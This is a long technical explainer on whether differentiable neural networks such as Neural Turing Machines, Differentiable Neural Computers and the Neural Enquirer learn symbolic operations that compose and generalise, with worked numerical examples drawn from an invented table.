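# Can end-to-end differentiable neural networks learn symbolic operations that compose and generalise?

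## What does it mean to learn operations that compose?

Some neural networks learn from examples alone to carry out exact procedures, such as adding two numbers or answering a question from a table. An *operation* here is a step with an exact rule, such as adding two digits or keeping the rows where the year is after 2008. Operations *compose* when one works on the result of another. A network is *end-to-end differentiable* when calculus can trace the error at its output back through every part, so that one training method can adjust all the parts together. Researchers have built such networks for simple algorithms, table queries, arithmetic and logic. They still disagree about whether the networks learn the operations or only something that gives the same answers on familiar cases, a disagreement that goes back to a 1980s debate about the human mind.

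A small invented table makes the difference concrete.

| Host city | Year | Participants | Medals | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 1988 | 2,100 | 640 | 14 |
| Belmont | 1992 | 4,300 | 1,150 | 21 |
| Corvale | 1996 | 2,800 | 890 | 17 |
| Dunmore | 2000 | 1,500 | 420 | 12 |
| Eastholm | 2004 | 3,600 | 970 | 19 |

The question "How long was the game with the most medals among those with fewer than 3,000 participants?" follows a pattern that Yin, Lu and colleagues (2015) put to a network in *Neural Enquirer*. Answering it by hand takes three operations. First, filtering by number of participants leaves Arden, Corvale and Dunmore. Next, taking the maximum of the medals column among those three selects Corvale, with 890. Finally, looking up the length in Corvale's row gives 17 days. The order matters because taking the maximum first selects Belmont, which the filter then removes, leaving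 no answer. The number of operations that must be done in sequence is the question's *compositional depth*, which is three here.

An ordinary program with those three instructions answers the question for any table with these columns. Nothing in the instructions refers to Corvale, to five rows or to the number 17, so a table of 5,000 rows only takes longer. A network trained on examples may not generalise this way, because training adjusts it until its answers match the correct ones, and many different procedures can produce the same match. In the table above, Corvale is in the middle row and 17 is the median duration, so a network that had learned to report the middle row or the median duration would get this example right. A large training set would expose these coincidences, but subtler ones can survive. If games with many medals also tend to last long, a network can use the days column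 and seldom need to compare medals.

### Networks and training

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, a unit adds up the activity of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and usually passes the sum through a simple function that may, for instance, squeeze it between 0 and 1. Training starts from random weights. The network produces an output, and a number called the *loss* measures how far that output lies from the right answer. *Backpropagation* then works out, by the chain rule of calculus, how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and *gradient descent* moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

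w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L the loss and η the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

A *recurrent network* reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes from each new item and the previous state. It can therefore take input of any length, but everything it has read must fit into that one state. Long inputs make training hard because the error signal must travel back through every step. If each step shrinks the signal by a tenth, about 0.00003 of it remains after a hundred steps. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design from 1997, reduces this problem with a protected store. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gives the core idea as x(t+1) = x(t) + g · i(t), where x is the stored value, i the new input and g a gate that depends on the context. The old value passes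 from step to step without multiplication, so it does not fade.

*Attention* lets a network fetch information from any position directly. For each position in the input, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query (roughly, the information to look for), a key (the information on offer there) and a value (the content to pass on). It compares one position's query with every key and scores each match. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output is the average of the values, weighted accordingly. The *transformer*, the 2017 design behind today's large language models, stacks layers of attention and handles all positions in parallel, so it doesn't have to compress the whole past into a single state, as *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) points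 out. The tradeoff is that one pass through a standard transformer has a fixed number of successive layers, however many successive operations the question requires.

### Why the choice has to be soft

Filter, maximum and look-up all involve choosing, which is hard to train by gradient descent. Suppose a network has reached the three surviving games and scores them by medals divided by a hundred: 8.9 for Corvale, 6.4 for Arden and 4.2 for Dunmore. A hard choice takes the highest score and returns 17 days. Raising Arden's score doesn't change the answer until Arden overtakes Corvale, when the answer jumps to 14. The slope of the answer with respect to the score is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so it gives no direction for adjusting the weights that produced the scores.

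*Soft selection* replaces the choice with a weighting. Softmax gives the three games weights of roughly 0.916, 0.075 and 0.008, and the weighted average of their durations is 16.73 days. Changing Arden's score to 6.5 moves the average to 16.71. The change is tiny, but it reflects a nonzero gradient that training can follow. A filter can be made soft in the same way, by giving each row a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it. Graves and colleagues do the same for memory, using "blurry" reads and writes that access every location to some degree, which keeps the whole system differentiable.

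The drawback is that the average is 16.73, not 17. Doubling all the scores sharpens the weights and brings the average to 16.98, but it also flattens the slope that training depends on. The imprecision can also build up over a chain of selections. If each of ten selections put 92 per cent of its weight on the right item, and nothing restored the sharpness in between, only about 43 per cent of the weight would follow the right path to the end. A designer can round at the last step by reporting the table entry with the most weight, but rounding in the middle of the chain during training brings back the zero slopes.

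### Tests that look alike

A network's *training distribution* is the range and mix of examples it learned from. The usual test uses examples set aside at random from the same data, so it checks only new cases of the same kind. *Out-of-distribution* tests deliberately change something about the examples, and what they change matters a good deal.

| What changes | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
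| Values | Cities such as Arden and Corvale | The same question about Fairhaven, a name absent from training |
| Wording | "How long was the game…?" | "How many days did the game last?" |
| Combination | Filter on participants, then look up; filter on year, then take the maximum of medals | Filter on participants, then take the maximum of medals |
| Length | Tables of up to 10 rows | Tables of 100 rows |
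| Nesting | "…with fewer than 3,000 participants" | "…with fewer participants than the game in Arden" |

Length and nesting are easy to confuse. A table of a hundred rows makes the input much longer but leaves the compositional depth at three. The nested question is only a few words longer, but it requires finding Arden's row and reading off 2,100 before the filter can start, which adds two operations. The answer changes to Dunmore's 12 days. A network might handle either change and fail at the other. Success with Fairhaven or a new phrasing is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence about composition because the sequence of operations is the same.

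*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) makes similar distinctions for language. It uses "systematicity" for recombining known parts, "productivity" for extending to longer inputs, and "substitutivity" for robustness to synonyms. It also proposes a test of whether a network computes the parts of an expression before the whole. Replacing 2 + 3 with 5 leaves the value of 14 − (2 + 3) unchanged, so a network that computes the inner part first should give the same output for both versions.

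Tests of new combinations, usually called tests of *compositional generalisation*, vary in strength. The philosopher Robert Hadley distinguished grades of them in the 1990s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A network passes a weak test if it handles "Mary loves John" without having seen that sentence in training. It passes a strong test if it does so without having seen "Mary" as the subject of any training sentence. For the table, a strong test would be a filter on participants when every filter in training used some other column.

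Most of this research scores networks by *exact match*, which *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) defines as 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for anything else, averaged over the test. This suits exact operations, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, but it can give low scores on long chains even when the network gets most steps right. If errors were independent, a network that performed each step correctly 99 per cent of the time would score about 82 per cent on chains of twenty steps, and one that did so 95 per cent of the time would score about 36 per cent. A steep fall in score as chains lengthen therefore need not mean that the network lacks the operation. On short answers, exact match can overstate a network's ability, because guessing at random among the five rows above is right one time in five.

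### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Doubts that neural networks could do this properly predate the networks discussed here. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. It argued that the representations in such networks are not made of parts the way a sentence is.

One consequence is the need for *variable binding*, the assignment of a particular item to a particular slot. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by switching on a set of features: John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates, Sally-as-patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on the same set. Similarly, a network that registered only which numbers occur in a table could not tell whether 890 medals went with 17 days or with 14. A separate feature for every combination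 would solve the problem, but Fodor and Pylyshyn estimated that this would take about as many features as a language has sentences.

The other consequence, they argued, is that a network can never have an ability that works on structures of any length. Adding tape to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gives it more memory without changing its program. Adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore, in their view, the computation itself.

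Yet they conceded that a network can implement a Turing machine, and therefore any structured symbols, but argued that such a network would be an implementation of the classical theory of mind rather than a rival to it. That may be a fair point about psychology, but it is no objection for anyone who wants a network that answers table queries. For that purpose, training would have succeeded if it produced a small symbolic machine inside the network.

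Connectionists had several answers. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, observed that researchers had already made many attempts to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of dispute. In the same year, Paul Smolensky worked out a method of binding fillers to roles, where a filler is the item that occupies a role. The method represents each role and each filler by a vector, multiplies each filler by its role to produce a grid of numbers, and adds the grids: T = f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂. If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles, multiplying T by r₁ gives back f₁ exactly, so 890 can stay attached to Corvale. David Chalmers objected that the 1988 argument proves too much. As Russin and colleagues explain it, the argument relies on features that every network has, so it would also rule out systematic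 behaviour in a network that implements a symbolic machine. On variable length, Graves and colleagues note that recurrent networks read sequences of any length without modification, and they went on to give a network an external memory, meaning storage outside its hidden state.

### Representing, finding and testing

Smolensky's construction shows that a network can hold bound structure when a designer picks the vectors, but not whether training would find such vectors. Much of the confusion in the later literature comes from conflating three questions: whether a network can represent a procedure, whether training finds it, and whether a given test can distinguish a network that has learned the procedure from one that hasn't.

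Researchers have long known that neural networks can, in general, represent operations that compose. Recurrent networks can in theory simulate any procedure "*if* properly wired", as Graves and colleagues put it, but some designs are more limited. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reviews proofs that a standard transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what circuits of fixed depth can. A transformer whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can decide whether a path joins two points in a graph.

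The trouble tends to start in training. Chains of composed functions are "surprisingly easy to *express*" in transformers, according to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), but many experiments have found them hard to learn by gradient descent. The theory behind that finding is limited, because most of the proofs show that some worst-case function in a large family is hard to learn, which doesn't establish that the particular function an engineer cares about is hard. Training may produce a patchwork of subskills. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) followed small transformers as they learned arithmetic and found that they picked up subskills in parallel, in orders that differ from the textbook procedure, and made errors where half-learned skills competed.

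Hupkes and colleagues warn that a network may succeed on natural data through heuristics or memorisation, and may fail only because the data did not require it to learn the rule. Even a test on combinations absent from training may not show that a network can compose operations, because some combinations are equivalent. Filtering by year and then by participants gives the same rows as filtering in the opposite order, so a network that has seen one order has, in effect, seen both. Pruthi and colleagues studied this effect with operations on strings of letters. For "banana", keeping only the vowels and then taking the most frequent letter gives "a", and so does the reverse order. For "pepper", the first order gives "e" and the reverse gives nothing. When they removed such overlaps between training and test, the accuracy of *direct models*, which train on final answers alone, dropped to near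 zero.

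## How does a Neural Turing Machine learn a procedure?

The Neural Turing Machine (NTM), which Graves and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2014, joins a neural network to an external memory. The memory is a grid of numbers in which each row, or *cell*, holds a vector (a list of numbers). The 2014 experiments used 128 cells of 20 numbers each. The network, called the *controller*, receives an input and produces an output at every step. It also produces signals that determine where to read and write in the memory, and what to write.

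The memory returns to the same starting contents before every example, so anything the system learns about copying or sorting must be stored in the weights. The memory holds only the data for the current example. Adding memory cells doesn't change the number of weights, which, at least in principle, answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that enlarging a network changes its computation.

### Reading and writing

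The NTM chooses cells by soft selection. Each read or write *head* has a weighting w, with one number between 0 and 1 for every cell, and these numbers sum to one. Reading returns the weighted average of the cells:

r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i)

Here M(i) is the content of cell i. If all the weight is on one cell, r is exactly that cell's content. Writing takes two stages, an erase followed by an add. The controller produces an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a:

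M(i) ← M(i) · [1 − w(i) e] + w(i) a

The multiplication works entry by entry. Suppose a write with an erase value of 1 should replace a 5 with a 7. With full weight on the right cell, the 5 goes to 0 and then to 7. If the write is blurred, with a weight of 0.8 on the right cell and 0.1 on a neighbour that holds 3, the right cell ends up at 6.6 instead of 7 and the neighbour changes to 3.4.

### Choosing the cell

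The controller can find a cell by what it contains. It produces a key k, and the system compares the key with every cell by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Softmax turns the scores into a weighting:

w_c(i) = exp(β K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β K[k, M(j)])

K is the similarity and β is the key strength, which the controller also sets. Cosine similarity never exceeds 1, so without a large β the weights stay spread across the cells. For three cells with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, a key strength of 1 gives weights of 0.46, 0.34 and 0.21, while a key strength of 10 gives the best match a weight of 0.95.

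Content is the wrong guide for some operations. A procedure that multiplies x by y should work whatever values x and y have, so it has to find them by where they are. The NTM therefore lets a head move relative to its last position. An *interpolation gate* g, between 0 and 1, first mixes the content weighting with the head's previous weighting:

w_g = g w_c + (1 − g) w_prev

A *shift* then moves the result along the memory. The controller spreads a total weight of one over the allowed moves, for instance one cell back, no move and one cell forward:

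w̃(i) = Σⱼ w_g(j) s(i − j)

When the gate is one and there is no shift, the head moves to the cell that matches best. Adding a shift moves it to the cell next to the match. When the gate is zero, the shift moves the head from its previous position, so it can step through the memory one cell at a time. The cells form a ring, so a move past the last cell leads to the first.

Shifting causes blur because softmax never produces an exact zero. Suppose the head is squarely on one cell and should stay there, but the shift weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. After one step, 0.8 of the weight remains on the target. After two steps it is 0.66, made up of 0.8 × 0.8 plus the small amount that drifts back from the neighbours, and after ten steps it is 0.29. The last stage, *sharpening*, counteracts this by raising each weight to a power γ of at least 1 and rescaling:

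w(i) = w̃(i)^γ / Σⱼ w̃(j)^γ

With an exponent of 2, the first result becomes 0.64 on the target and 0.01 on each neighbour, so the target has about 0.97 of the total. Applying the same sharpening at every step keeps the target's weight near 0.96 indefinitely. But sharpening can't correct a head that is in the wrong place, because it strengthens whichever cell already has the most weight.

Training examples contain only inputs and correct outputs, with no labels for which memory cells to read or write. The network learns which cells to use from the gradient of the output error. If slightly more weight on a cell would have lowered the error, backpropagation computes how to adjust the key, gate and shift that positioned the head, and then the controller weights that produced them. The gradient also passes through the memory to the earlier step that wrote the cell, so storing and retrieving improve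 together.

### Copying

Graves and colleagues used a copy task to test whether this produces a procedure. They showed the network a sequence of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors, followed by an end marker. The network then had to output the vectors in order with no further input. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible sequences of 20 vectors, so the network could not have memorised them all.

The trained network copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120, it made a few local errors and duplicated one vector, which pushed every later vector back by one place. The output was still close to a correct copy, but it scored badly because scoring compares the sequences position by position. The memory could hold at most 128 vectors, after which new writes wrapped around and overwrote the earliest ones. An LSTM was almost perfect up to length 20 but failed quickly beyond it, even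 though it had about 1.35 million weights and the smaller NTM had only 17,162.

To find out what the NTM had learned, the researchers plotted the weightings of its heads during a test sequence. They summarised the pattern as a short program:

1. Move the head to a starting cell.
2. Until the end marker arrives, write each input vector to the current cell and move along by one.
3. Return to the starting cell.
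4. Read the current cell, output what it holds, move along by one, and repeat.

The network uses a content look-up to jump back to the start of the sequence and shifts to move from one cell to the next. The plots support this interpretation well, since the heads focus sharply on one cell at a time and the reads visit the same cells in the same order as the writes. The interpretation also predicts that copying should work at any length the memory can hold, and the tests at lengths 30 and 50 support this. But a program with these four instructions would never duplicate a vector, as the network did. One would expect a duplicate if a head once failed to advance, so the network only approximates the program, and longer sequences give it more chances to make an error. The plots also don't show how the controller produces the right signals at the right moment.

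The quality of the approximation depends on the training run. In *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, Janez Aleš (2016) trained the same design on the same range of lengths. To keep the test separate, Aleš trained only on sequences with unequal numbers of ones and zeros and tested only on sequences with equal numbers. Of 10,000 test sequences of length 120, the network copied 36 incorrectly, each with one wrong bit out of 960.

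### Counting, recall and sorting

Graves and colleagues used the repeat copy task to test whether the network could learn to run a routine in a loop. The network received a sequence of up to ten vectors and a number from one to ten, and had to output the sequence that many times, followed by an end marker. When they doubled the sequence length, it still performed almost perfectly. When they doubled the number of repetitions, it went on copying fairly accurately but lost count, and produced the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. They suspected this was because they had encoded the count as a single number on a scale, which doesn't extend easily past the trained range. In Aleš's version, the output contained an error in 4,418 of 10,000 cases for sequences of length 10 repeated 20 times, compared with 78 for sequences of length 20 repeated 10 times.

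The associative recall task required the network to follow a pointer. The network received a list of two to six items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then one of those items again, and had to output the item that came next in the list. The NTM learned this within about 30,000 examples, while the LSTM had not mastered it after a million. With a feedforward controller, which has no hidden state, the NTM was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items and averaged less than one bit of error on lists of 15.

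The memory plots showed a method that nobody had designed. At the end of each item, the controller wrote a compressed summary of it to a cell. When the query arrived, the controller computed the same summary, found the matching cell by content and shifted by one cell to the start of the following item. Training had therefore composed two separate operations, because the shift works on the result of the content look-up.

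The sorting result is weaker evidence. The network received 20 vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. It did much better than the LSTM, but the researchers reported results only at this size. The network wrote each vector to a position that was close to a linear function of its priority, then read the cells in order. It did not build a binary heap, a tree used for sorting, which the researchers had chosen 16 outputs to test for. Its method suits priorities spread evenly over a known range. Longer lists or bunched priorities would presumably crowd several vectors into the same cells.

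A fifth task was to predict the next bit in a 200-bit sequence. Each sequence was generated from a random table that gave the chance of a one after every pattern of five bits. The best possible predictor counts the ones and zeros seen after each pattern. The NTM seemed to keep these counts in its memory and slightly outperformed the LSTM, but never matched the best possible predictor.

### The Differentiable Neural Computer

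The NTM manages its memory poorly. It cannot prevent blocks of stored data from overlapping or free a cell for reuse. It records the order of its writes only by placing them in neighbouring cells, so it loses that order when the write head jumps. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) addressed these faults with a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC). The DNC keeps the weighted read, the erase-and-add write and the content look-up, but replaces the shifts with two kinds of bookkeeping.

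One mechanism tracks which cells are in use. Every cell has a usage value between 0 and 1 that rises when the network writes there. After a read, the controller can lower this value through a *free gate*. To find an empty cell, the system sorts the cells from least to most used. It then gives each cell a weight of (1 − its usage) × (the product of the usages before it in the list). For usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so nearly all the weight goes to the least-used cell. When two cells swap places in the list, their weights jump suddenly, and no gradient exists at that point. The designers ignored these jumps in training and found no harm from it.

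The other records the order of writing in a *link matrix* L, where L(i, j) is close to 1 if the network wrote to cell i directly after cell j:

L(i, j) ← [1 − w(i) − w(j)] L(i, j) + w(i) p(j)

Here w is the current write weighting and p marks the cell written last. Multiplying a read weighting by L moves the head to the cell the network wrote to next, wherever it is in memory. Each read head blends three modes: moving forwards in time, moving backwards in time and looking up by content.

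The researchers tested the DNC on graphs, which are sets of points joined by labelled links. They trained it on random graphs, each presented as a shuffled list of (from, to, link) triples, and then tested it without retraining on part of the London Underground and on an invented family tree. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) gives a typical traversal question, in which the DNC must name the station reached from Bond Street by taking the Central line for one stop, the Circle line for four and the Jubilee line for two.

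| Task | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Traversal | Seven-step routes on the Underground | 98.8% |
| Inference | Four-step relations such as "maternal great uncle" | 81.8% |
| Shortest path | Four-step routes on the Underground | 55.3% |

The best LSTM found in an extensive search reached 37 per cent accuracy on the easiest lesson of traversal, the easiest task. During a traversal, the DNC stored each triple of station, line and destination in its own memory cell. One read head followed the links forward through the list of instructions. The other used the current station and line to search for the matching cell, which contained the destination. In effect, the network learned the variable binding that Fodor and Pylyshyn called for, with each station in its proper role.

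These percentages measure transfer to new graphs more than to greater depth. The inference task used 400 relations with fixed labels, each representing a chain of two to five links. The network had to infer the chains from its errors, without being shown them, which is impressive, but the same labels appeared in training. The test chains had four links, which was within the trained range. On shortest paths, the system let the network choose only links that left the current station, and the network still found a shortest route only a little over half the time.

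The DNC learned to solve a block puzzle called Mini-SHRDLU by reinforcement, receiving a score for its moves without being shown the right ones. It first received up to ten goals, each a list of conditions such as "block 6 below block 2", and then the letter of the goal to carry out. Graves and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the first move from the memory contents with 89 per cent accuracy just after the goal was stored, often dozens of steps before any move. Guessing from the usual frequency of moves gave 17 per cent. They concluded that the network had made a plan. The classifier's accuracy shows that the memory held information about the coming move, but showing that the network used this information would require altering the memory and seeing the moves change.

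Every task except a set of short text questions needed a *curriculum*, in which the researchers arranged the problems in lessons of rising difficulty. The design could represent graph traversal, but gradient descent found the procedure only with a curriculum. The network usually had to solve 90 per cent of the graph problems in one lesson before moving to the next. In several tasks it forgot earlier lessons unless a tenth of the examples came from them.

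### Why training often failed

Other groups struggled to reproduce the results. Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015), in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, reported that the NTM with a small memory often converged well, "although not always". Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, examined seven open-source versions. Three had reports of gradients becoming NaN ("not a number", an undefined numerical result), which ends training.

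One cause was that the 2014 paper did not specify the initial values in memory. Five of the seven versions used random values. Collier and Beel compared this with learning the initial values and with setting every entry to 0.000001. On the copy task, the network reached near-zero error about 3.5 times faster with the small constant than with learned values, and with random values it did not reach near-zero error in the time allowed. With the constant, their NTM learned copying, repeat copying and associative recall at roughly the speed of the original. The constant made learning more reliable, but they tested only within the training range, so the results don't show whether the network generalises beyond it.

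The sharpening formula can produce NaN. If the weight is spread evenly over 128 cells, raising each share to the power of 22 gives a number too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic. Every entry becomes zero, and the rescaling then divides zero by zero. Faria and Candido Junior (2026) avoid this in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* by doing the calculation in logarithms, and they start every head on the first cell.

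The DNC had faults of its own. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness*, found three by studying its internal activity:

- **Look-up compares too much.** Suppose one number in a cell of 16 is a tag and the other 15 are data, all of size 1. A key containing only the tag gets a similarity of 0.25, and that score changes with the data, which should be irrelevant. Their remedy is a mask that tells the comparison which entries to ignore.
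- **Freed cells keep their contents.** The free gate lowers the usage value but erases nothing, so a later search can find an old tag and a new one with equal scores. They wipe the cell when the network frees it.
- **Links blur.** Imprecise writes add noise to the link matrix, and following several links in a row compounds it. They add a sharpening step like the NTM's.

The original DNC failed on a version of repeated copying with more repetitions than the 2016 researchers had used, while a DNC with wiping and sharpening reached zero error. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspected that the original handled the short version by using a different key for each repetition, and that it runs out of keys when there are too many repetitions. They could not confirm this, because the keys are hard to interpret. If they are right, high accuracy on the short version hid the fact that the method was not general.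 They also found that before sharpening was added, the network largely ignored the blurred links and relied on content look-up, which shows that training may not use a mechanism the designer supplies. Sharpening also made associative recall worse.

Further work tried to make training easier. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (2018) uses normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values in a steady range, and encourages the network to use its memory early in training. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) replaces soft selection with all-or-nothing reads and writes, which the model learns as an ordinary classification problem. This requires examples of the correct memory accesses, a form of *step supervision*, meaning training signals about the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

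### More memory and more time

Graves and colleagues claimed in 2016 that a trained DNC could use a larger memory without retraining. As evidence, they showed that a network trained on graph traversal with 256 memory cells handled larger graphs when given more cells. Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, found the opposite on shortest paths. They trained a network with 200 cells on graphs of up to 75 links. When they enlarged its memory to 1,000 cells, accuracy fell to nearly zero at every graph size, including those the network had mastered.

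They traced the fall to the content look-up, where softmax divides the weight among all the cells. Suppose the key strength is 10, one cell matches perfectly and the others have a similarity of 0.3. The match gets 85 per cent of the weight among 200 cells, but only 52 per cent among 1,000. Dividing the scores by a *temperature* below 1 before the softmax sharpens the result, and a temperature of 0.65 raises the match's share among 1,000 cells to 98 per cent. With that same setting, their network worked on graphs much larger than those in training. It did worse on small graphs, so they also let the memory grow with the input. The network's behaviour therefore depends on the number of cells, even if its number of learned weights does not.

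The DNC is also limited by the number of steps it can take. On harder problems, it gets a planning phase between question and answer, when it receives no input but can go on using its memory. For shortest paths, the 2016 researchers had fixed this phase at ten steps. Shamshoum and colleagues argued that a fixed number can't suffice for every input. A network might save steps by a constant factor if it packs several facts into one cell, but most interesting problems require more steps as the input grows. A fixed number of steps therefore limits the compositional depth the network can handle. When Shamshoum and colleagues set the number of planning steps equal to the input size, accuracy improved on larger inputs. Training took no more computation than with the smallest fixed number, because small examples finished quickly. For training runs that remained unstable, they varied the number of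 steps at random to favour methods that don't depend on a particular number.

### Trainable memory in 2026

Faria and Candido Junior ran the most direct recent test of the original design. They trained the NTM, a simplified version called the P-NTM and several standard networks on six tasks, including reversing a string, adding binary numbers and tracking whether a count is odd or even. Training inputs had up to 40 symbols and test inputs had 41 to 120, with extra memory cells for the longer inputs. They did ten runs per task, each from different starting weights, which makes it possible to distinguish what the design can learn from what it usually learns.

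| Network | Best run on each task, exact match at lengths 41–120 | Share of all runs that were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| NTM | 100% on all six | 35% |
| P-NTM | 100% on all six | 55% |
| Transformer | 21–65% | None |
| LSTM | 4–14% | None |

In the best runs, training found procedures that worked on inputs three times as long as those used in training. Most NTM runs were not perfect, though their accuracy averaged 97 per cent. All runs used the same data, so the difference lay in the random starting weights. Someone who needs an exact procedure would have to train several networks and test each on long inputs.

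The networks also received more help in training than in the 2014 tasks. When a calculation had intermediate results, such as the running odd-or-even count after each symbol, the networks were trained to output the correct ones too. The P-NTM depends on this training because its controller has no hidden state, so anything it carries from one step to the next must go into its output or memory. Removing the hidden state and content look-up lets it process all positions of a training sequence in parallel, up to 18.5 times faster than the NTM. The Neural GPU, an earlier attempt at parallel processing, had removed all explicit memory operations.

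The 2014 equations are still used. *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution* (2026), for example, includes a memory with content look-up, one-cell shifts and erase-and-add writes. Other designs give up part of the original aim to gain exactness. In *Modular Neural Computer* (2026), the designer derives the modules and their connections analytically, without training, which gives stronger guarantees but less generality.

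In language models, external memory has largely moved outside the network. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) traces the development from the NTM and the DNC, through transformers with built-in memory layers, to agents that learn by reinforcement what to store and retrieve. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) trains a language model to include read and write commands in its own text. A separate operation executes each command and inserts any value it retrieves. The model can then delete its intermediate work and keep the value. Each command accesses a single numbered entry, so it avoids the blurring that the NTM must correct by sharpening, but no gradient passes through the access to help the model learn which entry to choose.

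## Can a network learn to execute table queries from answers alone?

The Neural Enquirer, introduced by Yin and colleagues in 2015, learns to answer questions about a table from only questions, tables and correct answers. The training data don't specify which rows to keep or which column to compare. Like the Neural Turing Machine, the network reads by soft selection, processes what it has read and stores the result for the next step. It passes the table through a stack of five *executors*, layers that each carry out one step of the query, whereas the Neural Turing Machine has a controller that runs for as long as the input lasts. The Neural Enquirer also has to learn its operations, while the Neural Programmer, a design from the same period, chooses among operations that its designers built in. The Neural Enquirer learned queries of two or three operations almost perfectly, but it failed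 on more than a third of nested ones.

### Turning the question and the table into vectors

The network first gives every word a vector of 20 numbers, its *embedding*, which starts out random. A GRU (gated recurrent unit), a recurrent network simpler than the related LSTM, then processes the question forwards and backwards. Its two final states, joined end to end, form the query vector q, the only information the executors receive about the question.

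The table encoder then makes a vector for each cell. For row m and column n, it joins the embedding of the cell's content, L[w], to the embedding f of the column's name:

e(m,n) = tanh(W · [L[w(m,n)]; f(n)] + b)

W and b are learned, and tanh keeps each number between −1 and 1. The column name is needed because 2,100 could be a count of participants or of medals.

This encoding treats numbers as words. The vocabulary contains 120 place names and 120 numbers, and the network starts with no information that 890 is larger than 640, so it has to learn this from which answers are correct. That is feasible here because 120 numbers make only 7,140 pairs and a column of ten different numbers contains 45 of them, so thousands of tables can cover the pairs many times. But the network learns only an ordering of those 120 symbols, which gives it no way to place a number that isn't on the list.

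### Inside an executor

Each executor has a *reader* and an *annotator*. The reader chooses a column. A small network scores every column name, given the query and a summary g of the previous step, and softmax turns the scores into weights ω. The reader then takes the weighted sum of the cells in each row:

r(m) = Σₙ ω(f(n), q, g) e(m,n)

The weights don't depend on what the cells contain, so the executor reads the same column, or the same mixture of columns, in every row.

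The annotator records what follows for each row. It feeds four vectors into another small network: the cell just read, the query, the row's previous annotation and the previous summary of the table. With ℓ as the number of the executor, the new *row annotation* is

a(m)^ℓ = DNN([r(m)^ℓ; q; a(m)^(ℓ−1); g^(ℓ−1)])

where DNN stands for a network of a few layers. The executor then summarises all the rows in a *table annotation* by *max pooling*, which takes the largest value found in any row, separately for each of the 20 positions k in the vector:

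g(k)^ℓ = max over m of a(m)^ℓ(k)

Filtering a row requires only the information in that row. Finding a maximum requires comparing rows, and one row can affect another only through the table annotation. The fifth executor scores every cell in the table instead of producing annotations. Each score depends on the cell's vector, the query and the fourth executor's annotations, and a softmax over all the cells turns the scores into probabilities.

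These formulas don't use row numbers, and they apply the same functions to every row. Shuffling the rows or columns therefore leaves the answer unchanged, as Mou, Lu and colleagues (2016) note in *Coupling Distributed and Symbolic Execution for Natural Language Queries*. This rules out one of the accidental solutions described earlier, reporting whatever is in the middle row. The same weights can also process a table with any number of rows, though not necessarily correctly.

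### One query through the stack

This example uses the earlier question, "How long was the game with the most medals among those with fewer than 3,000 participants?", and the five invented games from Arden to Eastholm. The trained network's annotations are vectors that people can't easily read, so the numbers below are hand-picked to show one way the formulas could carry out the query, using a single position of the annotation vector. The query has three operations, so it needs only the last three executors.

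| Host city | Executor 3 reads participants | Executor 4 reads medals |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 1 | 0.64 |
| Belmont | 0 | 0 |
| Corvale | 1 | 0.89 |
| Dunmore | 1 | 0.42 |
| Eastholm | 0 | 0 |
| Table annotation | 1 | 0.89 |

Executor 3 puts most of its weight on the participants column, and its annotator writes 1 for rows with fewer than 3,000 participants and 0 for the rest. Executor 4 reads the medals column. Its annotator combines each row's medal count with the previous annotation, so rows that Executor 3 marked 0 stay at 0. Max pooling then puts 0.89 into the table annotation. Executor 5 compares each row's annotation with the table's. Only the annotation for Corvale's row matches, and the question is about length, so the cell in that row under "Days" gets the high score. If that score is 8 and the other 24 cells score 0, the softmax gives the answer, 17, a probability of 0.99.

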